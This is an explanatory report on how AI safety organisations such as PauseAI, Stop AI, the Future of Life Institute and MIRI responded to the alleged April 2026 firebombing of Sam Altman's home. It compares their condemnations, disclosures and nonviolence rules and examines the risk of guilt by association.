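# How AI safety organisations respond to violence committed in their cause's name, and the risk of guilt by association

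## The groups, the April 2026 attack and the terms used

AI safety organisations research, campaign or lobby to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction, mostly through papers, open letters, protests and meetings with legislators. A few people who share their fear, or seem to share it, have threatened or attacked AI companies and the people who run them. After such an incident, the organisations have to decide what to say, whom to exclude and whether to change their message, while critics ask whether that message helped cause the violence. These questions drew wide public attention after an attack on 10 April 2026 on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

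### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the house before dawn. It set an exterior gate alight and hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, they say, he was at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, hitting the glass doors with a chair and telling security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had travelled from Texas to kill Altman.

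Prosecutors base their account of his motive largely on a document that police say they found on him, the first part of which was titled "Your Last Warning". According to the federal complaint, he used it to argue against AI, call for the killing of AI company chiefs and their investors, list names and supposed addresses, and admit trying to kill Altman. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that he also wrote of "our impending extinction" and said that anyone who urges others to kill must "lead by example". On a blog thought to be his, he had predicted that AI would cause human extinction. If the document is genuine, fear of extinction was his stated reason, though it may not have been the whole cause.

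State and federal prosecutors have both charged him. The San Francisco District Attorney, in *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), listed eight state counts for the house and three for the headquarters, including attempted murder, arson of the gate and attempted arson of an occupied building. The second count of attempted murder is based on the allegation that he meant to kill anyone else at home. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The United States Attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

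Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to the state charges, which carry between 19 years and life, according to Newsday (2026). Attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill, and much of the argument has therefore been about his state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already told reporters that the case was "a property crime at best" and that he had been in "an acute mental health crisis", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). After his first appearance in federal court, she added that he had a history of autism and mental illness. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, had said that there was no evidence of mental health issues and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be", as Courthouse News reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's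 home*.

At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. Ward said afterwards that the defence was not seeking diversion for the time being. She also said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis in April and was now in treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A diagnosis made after an arrest is some evidence of a man's condition at the time of the act, but it does not settle what he intended. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, neither the state nor the federal case had come to trial, and Moreno-Gama is presumed innocent.

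It was also unclear whether he had acted alone. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and Maxwell does not report any link between the caller and a campaign group.

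### Other attacks and threats

The attack came in the middle of a series of incidents that differ a good deal in motive and in how much anyone knows about them.

- 2022 to 2025: six killings across the United States, which Courthouse News reports as linked to the "Zizians", a loose, cult-like group who see AI as a danger to humanity. The killings did not target AI developers.
- November 2025: OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at its offices.
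- 6 April 2026: someone fired 13 shots at the home of a city councilman in Indianapolis.
- 10 April 2026: the attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters.
- 12 April 2026: gunfire from a car near Altman's home.
- July 2026: the Wall Street Journal, in "The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives", reported threats against staff of OpenAI and of its rival Anthropic.

News outlets widely reported the gunfire of 12 April as a second attack on Altman. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, wrote that the house had come under attack "twice in three days" and described an escalating pattern. Police caught two suspects, aged 25 and 23, but Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that it was unclear whether they had targeted Altman in particular, and OpenAI said that the shooting had no connection with him. Counting the gunfire makes April 2026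 look like the start of a campaign against Altman, but if it is excluded, there is only one attack and one accused person, which is a poor basis for any claim about a trend.

The councilman in the Indianapolis shooting had spoken in favour of a data centre, one of the large computer warehouses on which AI systems run, and whoever fired the shots left a note reading "no data centers". Opponents of data centres complain mainly about the electricity and water they use and the strain they put on local grids. In the same month, voters near St. Louis with a similar complaint removed every incumbent who was up for election to their town council. People can object to AI on these grounds without believing that it will ever threaten human survival, and the note does not mention extinction. The shooting therefore counts as violence against AI and its supporters, but not as violence in the name of AI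 safety unless evidence emerges that the gunman held that cause.

Artists who say companies trained AI on their work without consent, and workers who fear for their jobs, also have their own grievances. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, warned after the attack on Altman that it is "easy to conflate" the various movements raising alarms about AI.

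### What an extinction warning claims

An extinction warning is a public claim that advanced AI may kill all or nearly all humans. The usual argument starts from what AI companies say they are trying to build. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". People who give the warning say nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system has the goals its makers intend. They argue that if its goals conflicted with human survival and it could out-plan the people trying to stop it, those people would fail. Many add that AI able to do AI research could improve itself, so the dangerous stage might arrive quickly and leave little time to correct mistakes. Futurism reported that Michaël Trazzi gave that reason in March 2026, when his group Stop the AI Race brought nearly 200 protesters to Anthropic's offices to demand that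 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly commit to a pause.

The warnings vary in strength. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI, has put the chance that AI now in development could "wipe us out" at 20%, a figure that members of Stop AI often cite, according to KQED. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in their 2025 book, whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis. A 20% chance of extinction would still be an appalling risk, but saying that AI may kill everyone is different from saying that it will, and later arguments about rhetoric are often about which of the two a speaker said.

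Leaders of the AI industry have also warned of the danger. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Trazzi cited such warnings in March, telling reporters that "the lab CEOs themselves" called the risk real. The leaders think they can manage the danger while they go on building, but the protesters think they should stop. Anyone who blamed a group merely for believing what an attacker believed would also have to blame Altman, the target of the attack, because he has publicly acknowledged the same danger.

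### The groups

Five organisations come up repeatedly in discussions of the attack, two of them with nearly the same name.

PauseAI is the oldest of the protest groups. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It wants a halt to what it calls "dangerous frontier AI"; "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable systems. It works through local chapters, lawful demonstrations and a forum, open to anyone, on the chat platform Discord. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the group explicitly rejects breaking the law. PauseAI also has a nonviolence policy, a rule setting out which acts a group forbids its members to commit.

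PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, based in Berkeley, California. It makes the same demand as the global group but focuses on Washington. Elmore was travelling there to prepare a Capitol Hill demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news about Altman's house broke. The separation mattered in the days that followed because Moreno-Gama had posted on the global Discord server, not in the American group's organising channels. Headlines about "Pause AI" did not always distinguish between the two groups.

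Stop AI came out of a quarrel within this movement. Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI, and they wanted to use civil disobedience, meaning open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political end, such as blocking a door and accepting arrest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men launched Stop AI in 2024. It wants the government to shut OpenAI down, which goes further than a pause. Three of its members chained themselves to the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices to keep employees from going to work, and the arrests that followed led to a criminal case. Outside the courthouse in November 2025, Reichstadter said he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes" (Levy, 2025). That same month, a member of the group's defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre.

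The group's leadership has since changed. Kirchner disappeared after the November 2025 alarm and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, and Goldman describes one current organiser as one of five co-leaders. The group is also small. Gazetteer SF, covering the trial over the blockade, reported that it was the only news outlet at the group's press conference. Stop AI has drawn attention largely through its confrontations with OpenAI and Kirchner's disappearance, so its publicity is a poor measure of how many people it speaks for.

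The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is older and better funded, and works through open letters, policy advocacy and grants. In a March 2023 letter, it asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. That letter inspired PauseAI's name, and the institute is now PauseAI's largest funder. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

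Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 under another name. For most of its history, MIRI did technical research on how to make a smarter-than-human AI safe. It concluded that this research would not succeed in time, so it now uses books, reports and briefings to warn the public and governments and to seek an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence.

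These distinctions are hard to see at a protest. Members of PauseAI joined the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic, and Stop AI also took part in that campaign. Someone looking at a photograph of the crowd could not have told which marchers belonged to a group that accepts lawbreaking and which to a group that expels people for proposing it.

### Condemnation, dissociation and disavowal

Condemnation and dissociation are different responses to an attack, though news reports tend to use "condemned" and "distanced itself from" interchangeably. Condemnation is saying publicly that an act was wrong. The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack the day it happened, when its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate about AI. Dissociation is saying publicly that the person who did it does not belong to the group or represent it. PauseAI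 dissociated itself from Moreno-Gama when it said that he had held no role there. A disavowal does both. Stop AI, for example, condemned the violence and said that the accused man had never been a member.

A disavowal combines a condemnation, which is a judgement, with a dissociation, which is a factual claim. Outsiders can ask only whether a group means its condemnation and acts accordingly, but they can check a dissociation against membership lists and forum records. Even an accurate dissociation can leave something out. Moreno-Gama had joined the public forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI, so saying only that he was not a member would have been true but would not have told readers all they wanted to know. Nor did his lawyer, Ward, make dissociation easier. After Moreno-Gama entered his plea, Ward described him as a kind and hard-working person who had been "publicly advocating for peaceful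 measures" against the danger of AI, which is how the campaigners describe themselves.

The groups fear guilt by association, which is blame that falls on a person or group for someone else's act because they share a belief, a forum or a cause with him, without evidence that they took part. Elmore complained of being "smeared with a connection to this event". Labels can contribute to this blame. Fortune called Moreno-Gama an "AI doomer" in the headline of Lozano and Oyekanmi's report, and two days later in the same magazine Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of the movement, applied the same word to Yudkowsky.

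Weiss-Blatt's own charge, however, goes beyond guilt by association. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but argues that talk of imminent extinction can still radicalise young and anxious followers. This causal claim could be true even if a group had no part in an attack, but showing that the attacker shared the group's beliefs is not enough to establish it.

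## What organisations say after an attack

The groups responded to the 10 April attack over about five days, and their responses differed more than the word "condemned" in news reports suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) came out the same day and is three short paragraphs long. Aguirre, the CEO, expressed relief that nobody was hurt and sympathy for Altman and his family. He called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and urged the police to hold whoever was responsible accountable "to the fullest extent of the law". He did not mention the institute's views on AI. Press reports linked the accused man to the PauseAI and Stop AI forums but not to the institute, so Aguirre had no contacts with him to explain.

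PauseAI had more to explain, because Moreno-Gama had been a member of its public Discord server. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) had appeared by 12 April, when The Decoder quoted from it in *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI condemned the attack, wished Altman and his family safety, and set out what it knew of Moreno-Gama. He had joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role, joined no campaign and attended no event. PauseAI banned him once the news broke. It admitted that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, as usual after a ban, before colleagues realised that investigators might need them. In the rest of the statement, PauseAI explained why it exists and accused some commentators of exploiting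 the attack.

According to Goldman, Stop AI wrote on X on 14 April that Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" It said he was given a firm yes and stopped posting, several months before the attack. The group added that its co-founders were removed after their "provocative statements regarding violence", as Duffy reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*. Elmore, speaking for PauseAI US, told Goldman that the attack was a "horrible event" and that her group had "no reason to think that this person had much to do with us".

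People at two other organisations responded under their own names. Yudkowsky, of MIRI, wrote a long essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation, wrote a short post that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter on AI, and his article is the fullest criticism of the statements by someone who shares the fear of extinction from AI. In the table, the entries for Stop AI and PauseAI US cover what Goldman and Duffy quoted.

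| Speaker | Date (2026) | Condemnation | Sympathy for the victim | Link to the accused | Prosecution | Own cause | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (Aguirre) | 10 April | "despicable and utterly indefensible" | Yes, and for his family | Not mentioned | Urged in full | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| PauseAI | By 12 April | "unequivocally condemns" | Yes, and for his family | Detailed: 34 messages, one warning, no role | Not urged; offers to speak to investigators | A full section | "as opportunistic as it is wrong" |
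| Stop AI | 14 April | Yes | None quoted | Detailed: joined forum, asked about violence, left | None quoted | Commitment to nonviolence | None quoted |
| PauseAI US (Elmore) | 15 April, interview | "horrible event" | None quoted | No official role; posts were on the global server | None quoted | Defends "democratic change" | Complains of a smear |
| Yudkowsky (MIRI) | April, essay | Yes, chiefly as futile | Wishes Altman free of fear | None given; probably "a rogue" | Not urged | At length | At length |
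| Calvin (Encode) | April, post | "beyond disturbing and awful" | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Whom each part is for

Most of the public reads only a line or two of any statement, and a journalist chooses which. In their passage on the groups' reactions, Lozano and Oyekanmi used Aguirre's last sentence and PauseAI's facts about the Discord server. The Decoder chose PauseAI's good wishes to Altman and its denial that Moreno-Gama was one of its activists. A group therefore has reason to write each sentence so that it makes sense on its own. Elmore's phrase "had much to do with us" works badly on its own, because a suspicious reader will ask how much involvement there was. PauseAI's list of what Moreno-Gama did and did not do leaves less room for that question.

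By expressing sympathy for the victim, a group also shows everyone else that it opposes what his company does but does not want him harmed. In a blog post after the attack, Altman called much of the criticism of his industry sincere and "quite valid", but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Aguirre and PauseAI condemned the attack but did not promise to change how they talk about AI.

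The police can use the facts in a statement, such as when the accused man joined, what he wrote and whether the records survive. A call for prosecution hardly affects them, because prosecutors will bring charges with or without it. It mainly influences members of the public who suspect the group of hoping for leniency. It can also prejudge a case, a risk Aguirre avoided by referring to "anyone responsible" and naming nobody.

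Members need to hear that the group will carry on. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, told Goldman that some of its members were anxious about being associated with the attack. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told Duffy that the group would "double down" on peaceful, lawful advocacy. Restating the cause serves the same purpose, but outsiders may see it as an attempt to use the attack for publicity.

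The hardest readers to write for are those tempted to violence. Yudkowsky addressed them as "impressionable young people who may consider themselves humanity's defenders". Some supporters of faster AI development had been taunting campaigners online, telling them that anyone who truly believed in the danger would attack. Yudkowsky argued that people who expected violence to slow AI down would be afraid of it, so those doing the taunting must expect to gain from it. *Taking political violence seriously*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a friend who felt a real pull towards violence, and argues that flat prohibitions such as Mowshowitz's opening lines do not answer a person in that state. "No exceptions" may reassure a victim, but it gives the friend no new reason to refrain from violence.

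These audiences can want opposite things. When Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, Stop AI disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms" in a statement reproduced on an online forum alongside WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. The statement closed with a message telling Kirchner that the group cared about him and that he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from", followed by "We WILL win." The message makes sense as an attempt to bring a frightened or angry man home. A commenter on the forum, thinking of the hundreds of people who had spent that day afraid of him, found the slogan "really inappropriate" and insisted that Kirchner's time working on AI issues had to be over. Another commenter defended the line about coming back, which presumably meant only that he had not yet hurt anyone. Stop AI might have done better to leave out the slogan and send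 Kirchner a private message, if it had any means of reaching him.

### PauseAI's claim to offer a peaceful path

PauseAI argued in its statement that groups like itself make violence less likely. It wrote that "the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is not silence" but desperate individuals acting alone, with no community around them and nobody urging restraint. Sizemore made the same case for Stop AI, saying its organising would "give people something other than violence to do".

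Mowshowitz accepted that PauseAI's condemnation was sincere and that no group is responsible for everyone who posts on its public server, but he thought PauseAI had not taken the consequences of its rhetoric seriously enough. His example was its claim that PauseAI "is that peaceful path" and that the attack showed the need for a thriving pause movement. He wrote that such talk "risks inflaming the situation further without much to gain". The words he quoted from PauseAI do not appear in the statement on its website, which makes the same claim at greater length, so he may have been quoting another version.

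Mowshowitz did not explain how the claim might inflame anything, but it plausibly could in two ways. Someone at an AI company could hear it as a warning to deal with the peaceful campaigners or face violent ones, though PauseAI gives no sign of intending a threat and was literally describing what it hopes to prevent. The claim also explains violence as what frightened people do when nobody offers them a better outlet, and a reader looking for an excuse to commit violence could use that explanation.

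The April case is little evidence for or against the claim. Moreno-Gama had found two peaceful movements before the attack and had belonged to PauseAI's server for about two years. If the charges are true, contact with these groups was not enough to restrain him. PauseAI can answer that he never came to an event or joined a campaign, and so was still the sort of isolated person it had in mind. Nobody can count the people whom a protest or a petition has kept from doing something worse, because they do nothing that makes the news. The claim is a reasonable guess, but a statement issued within days of an attack was a poor place for it, because a group that has just been linked to a suspect has an obvious interest in saying that the world would be more dangerous without it.

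Mowshowitz was harsher about Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder, calling his statement after the attack "quite bad". He did not quote the statement or give his reasons, so his verdict is hard to assess. He also referred to him as "StopAI's Guido Reichstadter", although the group says it had removed him the year before. Mowshowitz follows this movement closely, and if he still linked Reichstadter to the group, less attentive readers are likely to as well.

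### Whether "it would not work" is enough

Some critics found even clear condemnations inadequate, because the campaigners had called violence ineffective without also calling it wrong. The complaint has some force, since people who reject violence only because it fails could change their minds if they came to believe it would work. Potential targets will want a firmer commitment than that.

Yudkowsky's essay is the critics' best example. He chose not to "belabor" the reply that people who fear extinction may have morals, since some readers would find it unconvincing, and relied instead on the "one analysis that answers for all: It would not work." If one researcher or company dropped out, he argued, others would take over the work. He compared an attack to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate one was. Soares, his colleague at MIRI,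 made the same point: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Both men were answering people who think that belief in extinction commits a person to violence, so arguing that violence would fail was the natural reply. But Yudkowsky also called violence sinful and "very bad" in passing, and his comparison with puppies depends on the reader finding the act repellent.

Mowshowitz defended campaigners who argue that violence will not work. He wrote that they focus on this claim because it is "the non-obvious part of the equation", while nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral. He complained of "impossible standards" that shift once someone meets them. Critics tell a campaigner who calls violence useless that he should have called it immoral, and if he says both, they demand that he promise to condemn it even if it did work. Mowshowitz likened this to asking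 a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and then resenting the need to ask. He had met this last demand himself, writing at the top of his article that violence would be immoral "even if it were effective".

He is right that leaving out a moral judgement is different from denying it, but including one takes a single sentence, and others did so. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) quotes Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, as saying that "violence is wrong regardless of what cause someone believes they're serving". PauseAI's first statement had called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for", which describes the group more than the act. In a later post, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, it called the attacks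 "morally wrong" and said it avoided personal attacks because it thought them unethical, whether or not they would serve its goals.

Condemning violence only as futile also has a practical drawback, because readers will argue about the evidence. Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay did so at once, citing the American Revolution and the later careers of members of the Weathermen, a militant American group of the 1970s. *You can't trust violence*, another LessWrong post written in response to the attack, predicts that terrorism would backfire by discrediting the movement and inviting a crackdown on dissent. It also concedes that the best-known research on nonviolence concerns campaigns for independence or regime change, so its bearing on AI policy is "a little bit unclear". A public condemnation should not depend on whether that research applies.

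Other critics would reject any statement. Mowshowitz collected posts whose writers took the condemnations as proof that the campaigners were cowards or did not believe their own warnings. On that view, a group is dangerous if it approves of violence and insincere if it rejects it. The request for a plain moral judgement is fair, because a statement could meet it.

### Why outsiders discount disavowals

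Even a perfectly worded disavowal may persuade few people, and Yudkowsky thinks some of this distrust is reasonable. He wrote that if society took every disavowal at face value, a faction's leaders could gain by "sending out assassins and then publicly disclaiming them". Penalising a faction that appears to benefit from violence, whatever its leaders say, removes that incentive.

A statement condemning an attack is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that sincere groups are more likely to make it than insincere ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of groups that oppose violence would condemn an attack, and that 95% of groups that secretly welcomed it would do the same. An observer who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a group is sincere should raise them only to about 9.4 to 1 after reading its condemnation. If the group stayed silent, the odds should fall to less than 2 to 1,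 because only 1% of sincere groups would stay silent, compared with 5% of insincere ones. A group therefore gains almost no credibility by condemning an attack, but can lose a good deal by staying silent.

Yudkowsky also sees a danger in discounting too heavily what a movement's leaders say and do. If any attack damages the movement regardless, its opponents gain by provoking one. He compared this to police who dislike a march, let looters join it and then stop the marchers from driving the looters out. He thought AI campaigners were already being treated this way, with some of their opponents goading them towards violence while their leaders begged for peace. Examples of goading are easy to find. In one post that Mowshowitz collected, the writer asked Elmore why she did not go and bomb a data centre. These posts are by individuals, however, and Yudkowsky himself described "bad apples and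 not a bad barrel". They show that somebody could exploit the discounting, but not that anyone has planned to.

### Acts that make a disavowal more credible

If statements prove little because anyone can make them, better evidence of sincerity comes from acts that an insincere group would be reluctant to take. Disclosing contact with the accused is one such act, provided that the details are unwelcome and others can check them. Stop AI reported that the accused man had asked about violence on its forum, which was unflattering, though the account also shows the group applying its rule. PauseAI volunteered that it had warned Moreno-Gama and had started but not finished deleting his messages. The deletion was the riskier admission, since readers could easily take it for an attempt to hide something.

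PauseAI's disclosure still had gaps. It did not quote the message that its moderators had flagged. Goldman quoted one from 3 December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and readers who first saw it in the press might wonder why PauseAI had left it out. The statement also gave the date Moreno-Gama joined but not the dates of his posts. Duffy reported, with the group's confirmation, that Moreno-Gama had posted in the weeks before the attack. A group may have good reasons to withhold material, such as protecting a fair trial or the privacy of other people on the server, but it should state those reasons.

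In its November 2025 statement, PauseAI US stressed that it had never worked with Stop AI, but disclosed that it had collaborated with Kirchner on a protest outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024, before he helped to found that group. The disclosure weakened its effort to distance itself from Stop AI but made the rest of the statement easier to believe.

Helping investigators is riskier still for a group with something to hide, because it would be exposing itself. PauseAI stopped the deletion and invited investigators to get in touch. Handing over the complete record unasked would be stronger evidence than an invitation, but PauseAI did not say in its statement whether it had done so. Much of this help is private, however, and police may ask a group not to discuss it, so the public cannot give credit for all of it.

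The most persuasive thing an organisation can do is warn the target before an attack. In November 2025, Stop AI told the police of its fears about Kirchner and took steps to alert security staff at the major AI companies. The person who wrote *You can't trust violence* had also telephoned the companies about him. Few groups that hoped to benefit from an attack would give a warning that might prevent it. To use invented figures again, if half of sincere groups would give such a warning but only 2 in 100 insincere ones would, a single warning would raise an observer's odds that a group is sincere from 9 to 1 to 225 to 1. Stop AI's warning is better evidence of its intentions than anything it wrote in April. But it had expelled Kirchner, its co-founder, only in the week of the warning, and critics could still ask how he had come to lead it.

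A group could also choose not to use the publicity from an attack to promote its cause. The suspicion that Yudkowsky describes falls on factions that seem to gain from violence, so a statement that condemns an attack and then argues for the cause invites that suspicion. Aguirre's statement left the cause out. PauseAI and Yudkowsky would no doubt reply that critics were already using the attack to discredit the cause, and that silence would have conceded the argument. Condemning the attack in one document and arguing for the cause in another some days later would have met both concerns.

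### How far leaders' duty extends

Credible acts can show that a group did not want an attack, but not whether it should have done more to prevent one. Yudkowsky wrote that leaders "do have some responsibility to ask their people to please behave themselves", and he thought this was about as much as anyone could reasonably ask of a civic movement. In his view, nobody can expect leaders to succeed every time, given how common mental illness is in any population, and discussion of an important danger should not stop because some unstable person might react to it with violence. *You can't trust violence* adds that people join movements voluntarily and that "nobody can entirely control their direction". It calls blaming the whole movement a double standard, since Americans commonly treat other political killings as the acts of deranged individuals.

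Critics of the movement demand much more of it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should "take a serious look at what they have helped incite", as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that there had been warning signs all along, including the lockdown at OpenAI's offices in November 2025. She said the real question was "how long the people fueling AI panic expect to avoid responsibility" for where it leads. Asking followers to behave would not satisfy her, because she blames the message they hear the rest of the time. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that ideas "do have consequences". His colleague Jason Wolfe publicly objected to lumping all critics together as doomers, then softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks.

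The most useful position falls between these. Covarrubias thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack, but said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, so "preventing radicalization needs to be an active, ongoing effort". Mowshowitz similarly wrote that if violent people repeat a group's rhetoric, the group should look hard at its messaging, even if it did not cause the violence.

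Yudkowsky's point about mental illness supports Covarrubias's position more than it supports his own low standard. It is a good reason not to hold leaders responsible for every failure. But if a movement that warns of extinction will eventually attract someone unstable, its leaders can foresee that, and people who can foresee a danger usually have a duty to take some precaution against it. For these groups, that means writing down rules, moderating attentively and deciding in advance when to call the police.

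## What organisations do before an attack: rules, moderation, expulsion and warnings

PauseAI and Stop AI both had written rules against violence before the April 2026 attack. Stop AI exists because the two groups disagree about breaking the law.

### Where the written rules draw the line

People who join a PauseAI protest make eight pledges, set out in its *Protesters Code of Conduct*. In the first, they renounce "any form of physical or verbal aggression" and promise not to provoke it in others. They also agree to obey the law, to report threatening behaviour immediately to organisers or the police, and to talk about solutions more than doom. PauseAI counts property damage as violence, but this makes little practical difference to its volunteers, since smashing a company's window would be illegal anyway.

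PauseAI US has stricter rules still, which it described in a statement that circulated with WIRED's report on the lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025. Its volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities and the building's security staff about each protest. They ban placards that show blood or could otherwise suggest violence, as well as figurative language that could be taken for a threat. One volunteer's job is to keep the crowd from blocking the pavement.

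In its written proposal, Stop AI recommends barricading the entrances of AI companies and data centres, arguing that a criminal record will not matter if everyone is dead. It also writes, "We will never turn violent," and promises to condemn anyone who does. It counts property damage as violence, so members may block a doorway or chain the doors shut, but may not break the glass.

Some members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group that began in Britain, have been mentoring Stop AI. In its position paper on nonviolence, Extinction Rebellion says it is pointless to argue over whether breaking a window is violent, and goes by what the general public would think. It says most people would see masked figures who throw bricks and run as violent, but thinks they would judge differently if someone calmly cracked a pane and waited to take responsibility. It still rules out "significant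 property damage" because of the risk to other participants "by association".

| Act | PauseAI | Stop AI | Extinction Rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful rally | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Blocking a door and accepting arrest | Forbidden | A main tactic | Allowed |
| Damaging property | Forbidden | Forbidden | Nothing "significant"; otherwise depends on public perception |
| Harming people | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
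| Violence by others | Condemns it | Promises to condemn it | Does not condemn communities that justly defend themselves by force |

PauseAI's refusal to break any law follows from its aims. Its essay on respectful dialogue says that the group wants citizens, politicians and the industry to talk to one another, and its staff includes former AI engineers. Company employees are unlikely to talk to people who blocked their way to work. Elmore also told Goldman that her group vets volunteers and controls its message tightly to avoid association with extreme views. The fear behind this is that one violent act could "permanently brand the entire movement as extremist", as *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* puts it. A rule against all lawbreaking keeps members well away from such an act. It is also easy to apply, because volunteers do not have to judge how the public would view a particular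 offence, such as breaking a window.

Because of the rule, people who want to do more leave, as the founders of Stop AI did. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a 2024 post, sets out the group's plan to plead necessity, a defence in which the accused admits the act but argues that it prevented a greater harm. The group hoped that a successful plea would let it keep blocking entrances without legal penalty. Courts usually expect the defendant to show that the harm was imminent and that there was no lawful alternative. A prosecutor could cite PauseAI as a lawful alternative.

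Stop AI promises never to use violence, but its reasons depend largely on whether peaceful protest works. It cites research on civil resistance to show that peaceful campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, then concedes that civil disobedience "may not work either" and is worth trying "if we are all going to die". The document gives members few other reasons to remain nonviolent if they decide that civil disobedience has failed. PauseAI's protest code partly shares this weakness, since the only reason it gives for nonviolence is that violence would damage the cause.

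### Civil disobedience in late 2026

The disagreement was still going on when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest public offering on record. KQED, in *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), counted more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters. Around noon, dozens sat or stood in the doorway. Private guards could not persuade them to leave, and police arrested four people at about 2:30 p.m., according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). The police would not disclose the charges at the time. Officers in New York also arrested protesters outside the Nasdaq exchange that day.

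It is unclear which group, if any, organised the blockade. Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026), in the local news outlet Mission Local, is tagged "stopai", but that is thin evidence, and Focal News names no organiser. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, one of the people in the doorway, had known Kirchner through Stop AI and used to urge him to tone down his language. She told Focal News that "we have to take nonviolent direct action at the location of the crime". She was doing what Stop AI's rules expected of its members, whereas PauseAI would have forbidden its volunteers to join her.

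The rally's speakers came from a different part of the movement. They included David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of gambling with people's lives. Focal News does not report that either of them was among those blocking the doorway. But a lawful rally and an unlawful blockade on the same pavement look like one event to passers-by, and PauseAI US assigns a volunteer to prevent that confusion.

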